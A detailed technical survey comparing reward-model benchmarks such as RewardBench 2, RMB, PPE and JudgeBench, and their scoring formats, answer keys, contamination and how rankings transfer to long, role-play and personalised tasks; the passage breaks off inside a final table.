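| Focus | 495 | Responses that miss the question | The wrong responses answer an altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | The team wrote the items with help from AI models and checked them by hand |

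The answer key for Focus depends more than the others on how the items were built. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The correct response gives them, while the wrong ones answer altered versions of the question, discussing the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion. The team checked that this method worked but did not check every item, so the key is right only where the altered question differs enough from the original.

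For precise instruction following, it isn't obvious whether a poor response that obeys an instruction should beat a good one that breaks it. Malik and colleagues therefore had the same model write all four responses to a prompt, which keeps their general quality similar. They also removed instructions that would have ruined the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. For Safety, they left out categories where developers disagree about what a model should do.

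The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so each prompt in a small domain counts for more. A Ties prompt carries almost five times the weight of a Focus prompt. Small domains also add noise, since an accuracy of 40% on 160 prompts has a standard error of nearly 4 points. If we treat every domain's score as plain accuracy, an overall score of about 76% has a standard error of roughly 1 point. The top six models in the paper's results are within 1.4 points of each other, so another sample of prompts could easily change their order.

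### When several answers are right

The Ties domain tests judges on questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. A good judge should give the right answers similar scores. The domain's score combines two conditions: every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. The paper doesn't give the weights of the two conditions.

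Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red, green and blue at 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, and the wrong answer brown at 1.0. The model meets both conditions because every correct answer scores higher than brown, and the gap between the lowest correct score and brown's score (2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2) is larger than the spread among the correct scores (3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8).

Now suppose that blue gets 1.4 instead. It still beats brown, so the model meets the first condition. But the gap between blue and brown has fallen to 0.4 and the spread between red and blue has grown to 1.6, so the model fails the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores mean an 83% chance that a person prefers red to blue and only a 60% chance that a person prefers blue to brown. A policy trained with this model would learn to say "red" even though "blue" is also right.

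The second condition compares one difference with another, so doubling every score would not change the result. This matters because reward models use very different scales.

### The same judge, two kinds of score

A score on one-in-four items is not comparable with a score on pairs. To get an item right, a judge must rank the correct response above each of three wrong ones. If it wins each comparison 90% of the time and the comparisons are independent, it gets all three right with probability

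0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

The three comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same correct response. If that response gets a high score, it will probably win all three. A judge that scores at random wins half of its pairs, so if the comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct response first among four 12.5% of the time (0.5 cubed). It actually does so 25% of the time. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow bell curves of equal width, 90% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 78% on items with one correct response out of four.

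The same reward model could score 90% on RewardBench 2 if a paper splits the items into pairs, but somewhere in the seventies under the official scoring. The best result that Malik and colleagues report is 77.2%. A figure near 90% is comparable with that one only if the same format produced both.

The format also explains part of why leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first edition. ArmoRM averaged 91% on the first edition's pairs. Cubing its four section scores to estimate its accuracy at picking one response from four gives an average of 77%. It scored 66.5% on the five RewardBench 2 domains that use the one-in-four format, so the new items must be harder as well.

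*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the same judges in both formats. It covers 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, because what makes a response good depends on the situation. People want a summary to be concise, for example, but not necessarily a story. The benchmark has more than 18,000 pairs, plus lists of one good response and at least two worse ones, where the judge must rank the best response above all the others. GPT-4o got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists.

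Judges with similar scores on pairs can have very different scores on lists, so no single formula can convert one score into the other for every judge. On RMB's harmlessness items, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.1% and 66.1% on pairs, but 49.1% and 29.9% on lists. A likely reason is that one mistake is enough to fail a list, so a judge whose mistakes cluster in a few lists fails fewer of them than one that makes the same number of mistakes spread over many.

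Ranking a list of responses is closer to best-of-N sampling than comparing a pair, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, is closer still. One part of PPE takes 2,555 prompts from five established tests of knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single model, which the test's own program marks as right or wrong. Frick and colleagues then plot how often the response the reward model ranks highest is right as the number of available responses grows from 1 to 32.

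With a good reward model, the curve keeps rising because more responses mean a better chance that at least one is right. But more responses also make it more likely that a wrong one gets a high score because of a flaw in the reward model, and then the curve can fall. Many reward models had this problem on the coding test, and measuring their accuracy on pairs would not reveal it.

### Running a generative model on the same items

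To test a generative model, the organisers must also decide how to word the prompt and present the responses. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried two methods with the off-the-shelf judges. In one, the judge sees all four responses and picks the best. In the other, it rates each response separately from 1 to 10, and ties for first place earn partial credit. The paper's leaderboard shows the higher of each judge's two scores.

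The team did this to give the judges their best chance, since there is no agreed way to prompt them. Picking the better of two noisy results slightly raises a judge's score, and scalar models have only one result. But safety filters run by the companies behind some judges may have interfered with requests in the Safety domain, so a judge could lose points there for reasons unrelated to its judgement. Coarse ratings lose a judge credit on most items but can help on Ties, where a judge that gives every correct colour a 9 and brown a 2 has no spread among the right answers.

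An off-the-shelf judge's leaderboard position depends on both the model and its prompt, and the wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. On PPE's checkable pairs, Claude 3.5 averaged 68% with a prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, and 59% with one labelled Alpaca. On maths alone, it scored 86% and 63%. The Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the responses, which probably explains its advantage on problems with a right answer. With the Alpaca prompt, Claude did no better than Llama 3.1 70B.

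Generative judges can favor a response because of its position, so JudgeBench presents each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The judge gets the pair right if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that always chose the first response would score 0%, and one that guessed at random each time, without declaring ties, would score 25%. A scalar model scores each response separately, so order can't affect it and guessing gives 50%. A JudgeBench score of 50% is therefore well above chance for a generative judge but no better than chance for a scalar model.

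### Who decides which response is better

RewardBench 2 mixes several kinds of answer key. The other benchmarks mostly rely on one or two:

| Benchmark | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | Labels and known errors in existing datasets, with human verification |
| RM-Bench | People for facts in chat, programs for code and maths, and whether the response refuses for safety |
| RMB | Scores from GPT-4 Turbo |
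| PPE, preference part | Votes by users of Chatbot Arena |
| PPE, correctness part | Programs and known answers |
| JudgeBench | Programs and known answers, with a second check by GPT-4o mini |

PPE's preference part relies most directly on people. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter their own prompts, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. PPE contains 16,038 of these votes from 6,120 people, with prompts in more than 121 languages. The benchmark checks whether a reward model agrees with individual votes. It also uses the reward model's judgments to rank the 20 models that wrote the responses, then compares that ranking with the voters' ranking. A reward model can disagree with many individual votes and still get the ranking right if its errors don't consistently favour particular models.

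Frick and colleagues chose votes because they reflect how people use chatbots, and because new votes can replace old ones once developers have seen the test. Tan and colleagues object that ordinary voters often can't tell whether a difficult proof or program is correct, and may prefer a response because it is longer or sounds plausible. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different tasks, since votes are good evidence of which friendly email people prefer but poor evidence of which proof is valid.

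RMB depends on a model more than the other benchmarks do. GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good response to each query should have, then scored every response on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues paired responses with different scores, but left out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 or more because they were too easy. Three annotators compared a sample of the pairs, and their choices matched GPT-4's on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

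If that sample is representative, a judge that always agreed with the annotators would score about 75% on the helpfulness pairs, less than GPT-4o's 81.5%. Some of the disagreement between the annotators and the answer key surely comes from annotators' mistakes. But GPT-4o is closely related to the model that produced the key, and part of its lead over the annotators may come from the two models preferring similar responses.

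Requiring two models to agree, as RewardBench 2 does for factual accuracy, reduces each model's influence. But it misses errors that both make, and the items it removes are likely to be the difficult ones.

Checking answers with a program avoids relying on anyone's taste, but the program can be too strict or too lenient. Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checkers sometimes rejected correct answers over minor formatting. A judge could then have got the pair right by noticing the format, so the team also had GPT-4o mini check each answer and dropped the responses on which it and the program disagreed. A program can be too lenient on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess the right letter after nonsensical reasoning. Frick and colleagues discard most prompts on which fewer than 10% of the responses are right, partly to remove lucky guesses. Some responses to the remaining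 prompts can still be lucky guesses, which the program marks as correct.

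## Do generative reward models rank above scalar ones?

Neither kind consistently ranks above the other. An off-the-shelf judge led RewardBench 2 in June 2025, and trained generative reward models overtook it within weeks. The developers of a scalar model then reported higher scores than either. The gaps between the two kinds are often smaller than the effect of other choices, such as the base model, the training data and the weight given to each domain.

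### Half a point on RewardBench 2

In the results that Malik and colleagues published in June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 77.2%. The scalar model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Seven of the top ten were scalar models and the other three were off-the-shelf judges.

| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
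| Factuality | 475 | 65.7 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 55.3 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
| Math | 183 | 81.1 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 450 | 90.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 495 | 86.7 | 95.4 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 102 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| Official score (domains count equally) | | 77.2 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Recalculated (prompts count equally) | 1,865 | 78.9 | 83.0 | 81.1 |

The last row, which ranks Gemini last of the three, is recalculated from the domain scores; Malik and colleagues do not report it. Gemini judged about 29 more precise-instruction prompts correctly than QRM, which gained it 3.0 points relative to QRM in the official score. QRM judged about 61 more factuality prompts correctly but gained only 2.1 points from them, because the factuality domain has many more prompts.

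Counting every prompt equally isn't obviously fairer, since a domain's size partly depends on how many usable items the team could make. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the benchmark, told VentureBeat (*Your AI models are failing in production*) that users should look at the dimensions that matter most to them. Someone who needs a judge of factual accuracy might choose GPT-4.1, which had the highest factuality score in the published results (82.9%) but averaged only 72.3%.

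### The strongest scalar model

By July 2025, two GenRMs from the LMUnit series had reached the top of the leaderboard with 82.1% and 80.5%. They have 72 and 70 billion parameters, and they divide the requirements for a good response into small separate checks. Ai2 hid preview versions of models from the leaderboard that summer, according to the file history of its *reward-bench*, the web application that runs the leaderboard. The Gemini model that led in June was a preview version.

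*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores and describes eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The best of the standard models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, and an experimental version scored 86.5%. The developers measured both scores themselves.

The training loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the improvement comes from the data. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage of selection combined human and machine labelling:

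1. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user wanted and how to judge them.
2. Human annotators used these descriptions to label a small set of pairs. They could search the web, run code or consult a language model, but had to make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trained a scalar reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For each human-labelled pair that the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieved fewer when the model was right and confident. If the model gave the correct preference a probability of 0.7, the number was 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, rounded up to 3.
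4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The team ran this cycle eight times and collected about a million pairs. No people took part in the second stage. The team trained another reward model on the human labels alone, then used it to filter tens of millions of remaining pairs. One filter kept a pair only if its existing label agreed with the new model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. The experimental version was also trained on some of the discarded pairs, with their chosen and rejected responses swapped.

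Fewer than 20 annotators together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. This comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs. Even the paper's upper limit of 500,000 would be less than 2% of the final training data.

This small share had a large effect. In an experiment on the first cycle, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for those who had the descriptions and outside tools.

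Skywork-Reward-V2 is awkward evidence for scalar models over generative ones because, although it outputs a number, off-the-shelf generative judges helped label its training data. The pairs in the second stage started without any human labels. The team used generative models to collect the data, which only had to be done once, and a scalar model that takes little compute afterwards.

Across seven benchmarks, the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 85.8% and the experimental version 88.6%. The best earlier scalar model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 73.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 70.8%. Few trained generative reward models have results on all seven benchmarks, but several have results on RM-Bench, where RM-R1 scored 83.9% and the standard Skywork model 92.8%.

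General reasoning models did better on JudgeBench, the test of difficult questions with right answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 86.2% and the experimental Skywork model 83.4%. But these averages give 42 coding pairs the same weight as 154 knowledge pairs. Working back from the category scores gives 286 correct out of 350 for the Skywork model and 283 for o3-mini. This reverses the ranking again, although a difference of three pairs is too small to mean much. JudgeBench also judges each pair in both orders, which is stricter on generative judges.

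Some of Skywork's high scores may reflect agreement with other models more than with people. The standard model scored 86.4% on RMB, although human annotators agreed with the benchmark's GPT-4 answer key only 75 to 78% of the time. When Liu and colleagues compared their models directly with human judgements, the standard model agreed 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. That 6.9-point lead is smaller than its 12.6-point lead on RMB, where GPT-4o scored 73.8%.

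### The strongest generative models

*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mix-GRM, a GenRM that reasons differently for different tasks. For matters of preference, such as the tone of a reply, it is trained to compare the responses on many criteria. The team made each training rationale for these tasks by sampling several rationales, merging their criteria and dropping the rarest. For questions with a right answer, Mix-GRM is trained to solve the problem first, then use its solution to judge the responses on about three criteria.

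The model starts from Qwen3-8B-Base. It learned from 9,000 of these rationales, followed by reinforcement learning on 21,000 examples in which only the verdict earned a reward. The paper's comparison includes one scalar model, the 2024 Skywork-Reward model with 8 billion parameters, and several generative ones:

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RewardBench 2, as pairs | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE | Average |
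|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Off-the-shelf judge | 95.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off-the-shelf judge | 95.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 86.4 |
| Mix-GRM, 8B | Trained GenRM | 91.8 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | Scalar | 93.9 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| FARE-8B | Trained GenRM | 86.3 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 62.5 | 75.9 |
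| RubricRM-8B | Trained GenRM | 86.7 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 78.5 | 62.5 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | Trained GenRM | 76.8 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

The scalar model beat Mix-GRM on both editions of RewardBench and lost on the other three tests. It also had a higher average than the six trained GenRMs from other developers, three of which the table above omits. The abstract says Mix-GRM surpasses leading open models by an average of 8.2%. That is its margin over the mean of all seven competitors, and it leads the best of them by 2.9 points.

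Matching the reasoning to the task helped. After reinforcement learning, Mix-GRM scored 72.6% on preference items and 78.7% on items with right answers, compared with 68.9% and 76.4% for a version trained on ordinary rationales. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging preferences calls for broad reasoning, while judging correctness calls for depth. The results after the first stage of training clearly showed this pattern, but after reinforcement learning, a version trained only on the problem-solving rationales scored 71.0% on preferences, the same as one trained only on the broad ones.

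The two off-the-shelf judges scored at least 7 points above Mix-GRM on average, with no training as judges. They are much larger general models, so the strongest generative results here are better evidence of the language model's strength than of how well methods for training judges work.

*RightDiff* compares its GenRM with older scalar models, such as ArmoRM and InternLM2, but omits Skywork-Reward-V2, which came out eight months earlier. A claim that generative models beat scalar ones is weak if it relies on comparisons with scalar models from 2024.

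Mix-GRM and one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models both start from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so we can roughly compare them. The Skywork model scored 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench, while Mix-GRM scored 91.8% and 82.7%. The scores are close, but Mix-GRM used 30,000 training examples and the Skywork model used 26 million pairs. This could mean that written reasoning lets a judge learn from less data. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because other models helped prepare Mix-GRM's rationales and the two papers may have run the benchmarks differently. For the 2024 Skywork model, one paper reports an RM-Bench score of 72.4% and the other reports 64.7%.

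RewardBench 2 scores are especially hard to compare across papers. Zhang and colleagues split its items into pairs, so the 2024 Skywork model scores 79.7% in their paper but 71.7% under the official scoring. Their 92.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore doesn't show that it outperforms Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored 84.1%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) keeps the choice among four responses but drops the Ties domain, sets aside 100 items from each remaining domain to develop its method, and averages three runs.

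Dropping Ties can change the ranking by itself. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first in the June 2025 results, with 77.0%. Other papers don't use RewardBench 2 at all. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, tests its GenRM on the first RewardBench and RM-Bench.

### Different base models, data and prompts

A fair test of the generative format would keep everything else the same. Mahan and colleagues came close when they trained a generative judge and a scalar judge from the same Llama model on the same labels, and the two performed equally well on data similar to their training data. Leaderboards instead compare finished models that differ in several ways.

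Changing only the base model can produce a larger gap than most gaps between generative and scalar models. Skywork-Reward-V2 includes two scalar models of the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs. The one built on Llama 3.1 averages 85.8% over seven benchmarks, and the one built on Qwen3 averages 79.3%. This 6.5-point gap is more than twice Mix-GRM's lead over the 2024 Skywork model.

Training data also affects which domains a model is good at. Malik and colleagues trained scalar models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two collections of preference pairs, one from Skywork and one from Ai2's Tulu project. The model trained on Skywork's data scored 92.3% on Focus and 62.5% on Factuality, while the model trained on Tulu's scored 76.2% and 75.4%. QRM's 8.7-point lead over Gemini on Focus may therefore reflect its training data rather than an advantage of scalar models.

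The top-ranked scalar models are not independent of one another. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on the first RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Their success shows that one recipe worked well, which is weaker evidence for scalar models than 16 separate successes would be.

Off-the-shelf judges' scores also vary with the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7% on RewardBench 2, almost 10 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. On the maths items, Pro scored 53.4% and Flash 81.1%. Flash is unlikely to be that much better at maths, so the prompt or the answer parsing probably explains much of the gap. Malik and colleagues tried only two prompting methods, and another prompt could change any of these models' rankings.

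### Test prompts in the training data

A reward model may score well on a benchmark because it saw the same prompts in training. In the best-documented case, *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the first release of Skywork's preference data, with 80,000 pairs, accidentally included prompts that overlapped with RewardBench. The team removed the affected pairs from the subset responsible and published the remaining 77,000 or so as version 0.2.

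After retraining without the RewardBench prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, 0.6 points higher than before, although one would expect the removal to lower its score. Its Chat score fell by 1.1 points, while its other three scores rose. On RewardBench 2, whose prompts were new, the retrained model scored 71.7%, compared with 73.1% for the original. Memorised RewardBench answers couldn't have helped the original there, so changes of about a point may simply be variation between training runs.

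The overlap seems to have had little effect here, perhaps because a shared prompt doesn't reveal which of the benchmark's responses is better. It could do more harm where the responses overlap too. *Skywork-Reward* warns that other datasets have the same problem. Other developers also built on Skywork's models and data, so an overlap in one collection can spread to many leaderboard entries.

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues removed every training item that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt. They then searched for runs as short as five tokens in both prompts and responses, used a language model to rule out common phrases, and found no real overlap. This search finds copied text but can miss a reworded question. Outsiders also can't run it on Gemini or Claude, because their developers don't publish the training data.

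### Tuning to a benchmark

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its items. If they try many versions and release the one with the highest score, some of the gain will be specific to that test. Liu and colleagues judged their labelling methods by average benchmark scores, so the benchmarks may have influenced the Skywork-Reward-V2 recipe even though their prompts weren't in the training data.

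Benchmarks agree closely when the models differ greatly in quality. Across 17 scalar models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with the first RewardBench and 0.89 with PPE's human votes. The models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 6% to 73%, partly because the team had deliberately trained some on reversed labels, and any reasonable test can identify those. Among stronger models, Liu and colleagues found that when a RewardBench score rose from about 80% to over 90%, results on newer benchmarks could improve, worsen or stay the same.

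QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the scalar runner-up from June 2025, is an extreme example. It scored 94.4% on RewardBench and 76.7% on RewardBench 2, but when Liu and colleagues ran it on PPE's human votes, it agreed with only 52.3%, barely better than chance. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older scalar model of the same size and family, agreed with 60.3%. GPT-4o, almost 12 points behind QRM on RewardBench 2, agreed with 67.7%. QRM may have learned preferences that suit the two RewardBench tests and little else, or Liu and colleagues may have had a technical problem running a competitor's model.

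## Do the rankings hold across tasks and media?

A high rank on general text is only weak evidence that a reward model will rank high on other material. Rankings on general text agree moderately with rankings on long documents, but they don't seem to agree at all with rankings on role-play. With images, the top model changes from one benchmark to the next.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on answers that can run to thousands of tokens. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lengthens the input instead, and its benchmark, Long-RewardBench, includes prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can pick the response that suits a particular user. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on chatbots that play a character, and *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat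 and colleagues, 2025) covers images as well as text.

| Benchmark | Contents | Source of the labels | Best generative model | Best scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form RewardBench | About 1,580 prompts | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro; programs for maths | GPT-4.1, 74.6% | Skywork-Reward-V2 3B, 74.9% |
| Long-RewardBench | Seven domains, in pairs and lists | Automatic metrics | Qwen3-8B with extra training, 43.9% | Not in the main comparison |
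| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 pairs | Responses written to meet or miss a user's criteria, checked by people | Gemini 3 Flash, 74.6% | InternLM2 7B, 70.9% |
| RoleRMBench | About 430 pairs | Existing labels and three annotators | GPT-5 mini, 69.3% | InternLM2 20B, 70.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 pairs | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro, 75–80% | – |

Huang and colleagues give a total of 1,816 prompts, but their five subsets add up to about 1,580. The size of RoleRMBench is inferred from its percentages, which fit 50 to 71 pairs per ability, and GPT-5 mini's average comes from the online *RoleRMBench Leaderboard*. The RoleRMBench row leaves out RoleRM, Ding and colleagues' scalar model for role-play, which scored 88.3%. The Personalized RewardBench scores are averages over three domains.

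### Long answers

Long-form RewardBench covers question answering, chat, writing, maths reasoning and answers based on retrieved documents. Outside maths, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen response beat three rejected ones. The answer key uses no human labels. Chosen responses average 3,208 tokens, compared with 2,741 for rejected ones, so a judge that favours length has some advantage.

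Huang and colleagues print each model's scores on both editions of RewardBench beside its long-form score, which lets us measure how far the orders agree. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. GPT-4.1 ranks second of 22 on long answers and 12th on RewardBench 2, so its d is 10 and it adds 100 to the sum. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a scalar model, goes from ninth on RewardBench 2 to 21st and adds 144. With tied models sharing the average of their ranks, the sum for all 22 is 694:

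ρ = 1 − 6 × 694 / (22 × 483) = 0.61

The paper gives scores on the first RewardBench for only 16 of the models. Their squared rank differences add up to 632, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 632 / (16 × 255) = 0.07, which is almost no agreement. On the same 16 models, ρ is 0.54 for RewardBench 2, so the older leaderboard looks like the worse guide.

Both correlations come from small samples. Rough 95% intervals run from 0.25 to 0.82 for the first and from −0.44 to 0.55 for the second, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models share base models and training data. One score is also doubtful, because Huang and colleagues list the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 at 74.5% on RewardBench 2, while its developers reported 84.1%. Using the higher figure changes ρ only from 0.61 to 0.60.

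The paper concludes that scalar models do better overall, although three of its top six are off-the-shelf judges. The scores of the top scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2 3B, look odd. It got 87.5% on question answering, where no model outside its series got more than 61.1%, but had the lowest score on retrieved documents, 57.3%. The 8-billion-parameter model in the series has the same pattern, so the two columns may have been swapped for this series. The maths results are clearer, with Gemini 2.5 Flash picking the correct solution 90.2% of the time and the best scalar model 78.7%.

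The scoring method affected generative models' results more than the choice of model did. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% when it picked from all four responses at once, but 40.8% when it graded them separately. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1%. Part of the drop comes from ties for first place, which Huang and colleagues count as failures.

Generative models trained as judges did worst. RISE-Judge, with 32 billion parameters, gave an invalid answer on 23.3% of the four-response items, and Skywork-Critic 8B on 68.8%. Both were trained only to choose between two responses, and they often couldn't follow an instruction to choose among four. Someone who picked either model for its accuracy on pairs would have had trouble using it for best-of-N sampling.

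Huang and colleagues tested where judges miss errors by planting false statements or harmful phrases in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and putting a harmless counterpart in the same place in the chosen version. GPT-4o found fewer of the errors as responses grew longer, especially errors in the middle. A scalar Skywork model handled length better but was most accurate when the error came near the end. Comparing one model of each kind can't establish a general difference between generative and scalar models, but a second experiment also suggests that length affects them differently. When the team trained both kinds on preference pairs of different lengths, the scalar models did about equally well regardless of training length, while the generative ones generally improved with longer examples.

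### Long inputs

In Long-RewardBench, a judge has to check responses against a long context, such as a document the user asked about. Tang and colleagues took questions with reference answers from existing datasets, had several models respond, and ranked the responses with automatic metrics. They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, so a good summary in different words can rank below a poor one that reuses the reference's phrases.

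Most judges scored below the 37.5% that the paper gives for random choice, so their scores partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Gemma 2 27B scored zero on pairs with 16,000 tokens or more, probably because the input exceeded its context window.

Skywork-Critic had trouble with lists here too. It chose correctly on about 49 to 60% of pairs, depending on the domain, but ranked almost no lists correctly. Of the 12 models that Tang and colleagues tested without further training, it had the highest score on the first RewardBench (89.0%) but came seventh on Long-RewardBench (29.6%). Qwen2.5-72B went the other way, from sixth to first. Across the 12 models, Σd² is 103.5:

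ρ = 1 − 6 × 103.5 / (12 × 143) = 0.64

ρ is 0.55 when computed using only the pairs that the team grouped by length. Both figures suggest moderate agreement, but with 12 models, a ρ of 0.55 is still narrowly compatible with no agreement.

Accuracy sometimes rose with input length. In a preliminary test, all four judges' accuracy fell below 50% at 4,000 tokens. But in the larger comparison, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 61.4% on pairs with 4,000 tokens to 80.8% at 128,000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 57.9% to 80.9%. The longest items may be easier for other reasons, so the results don't isolate the effect of length.

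Training a model to judge long inputs can also raise its Long-RewardBench score while lowering its RewardBench score. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on judgements of long documents, then on pairs of judgements in which one explanation supported its verdict and the other did not. The model's Long-RewardBench score rose from 31.3% to 43.9%, the best in the comparison, but its RewardBench score fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. Two scalar models given the same training gained only about 2 points each.

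### Role-play

RoleRMBench gives the judge a character profile and a conversation, then two candidates for the next message. It covers seven abilities, including telling a story, moving between scenes, staying in character and keeping the user engaged. When a source dataset had no preference pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote candidate responses, and three annotators with at least a master's degree in natural language processing compared them. They kept a pair only if the chosen response was better in at least one respect and no worse in the others.

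Several models that do well on general text did badly on role-play. INF-ORM scored 76.5% on RewardBench 2 but only 58.5% on these role-play pairs, where a random guess is more likely to be right. The 2024 Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 52.0%. The Llama 3.1 version of the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 beats the Qwen3 version on general benchmarks but trailed it on role-play, 64.2% to 70.1%.

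Ding and colleagues don't print RewardBench 2 scores, but 11 of their models also appear in Huang and colleagues' table. With 84.1% for the larger Skywork-Reward-V2 model, Σd² is 305.5:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 305.5 / (11 × 120) = −0.39

GPT-4o is last of the 11 judges on RewardBench 2 and second in role-play, while INF-ORM is second on RewardBench 2 and second to last in role-play. The rough 95% interval for the correlation between the two runs from −0.80 to 0.27, so we can't conclude that good general judges are bad at role-play. But these results don't support choosing a role-play judge by its general rank.

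Ding and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that rewards correctness and relevance rather than tone or storytelling. That fits the results, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, which scored about 69%, did no better than the best scalar models. The top scores are also very close. With 50 to 71 pairs per ability, a model's average has a standard error of about 2 points, so InternLM2 20B's lead over GPT-5 mini is weak evidence that it is the better model.

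### One user's preferences

Personalized RewardBench starts from questions that real users asked about the arts, lifestyle and society, along with criteria describing what each user wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and another that avoided them. Five annotators rated both, and the team rewrote the responses they found unsatisfactory.

Both responses in a pair are supposed to be good in general and to differ only in how well they suit the user. On a five-point scale, the chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's criteria, and the rejected ones about 1.5. But the rejected responses were also rated somewhat less helpful (4.30 versus 4.97 in the society domain), so a judge could get some pairs right without knowing anything about the user.

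In the main test, Ma and colleagues left out the user's profile, so the judges had no information about the user. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. Using a separate model to turn the history into explicit criteria restored accuracy and often improved it. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the true criteria, its accuracy rose from about 75% to between 97.8% and 99.1%. So the main obstacle is working out what a user wants, which a general leaderboard doesn't test.

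InternLM2 7B, a scalar model from 2024, averaged 70.9%, compared with 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67.7% for GPT-5.1. The best model trained as a generative judge, R3 with 14 billion parameters, averaged 69.6%.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether their ranking predicts downstream performance. They used six scalar models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small Qwen model, and then to train the Qwen model with PPO. Another language model scored the results against each user's criteria.

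| Scalar model | Benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
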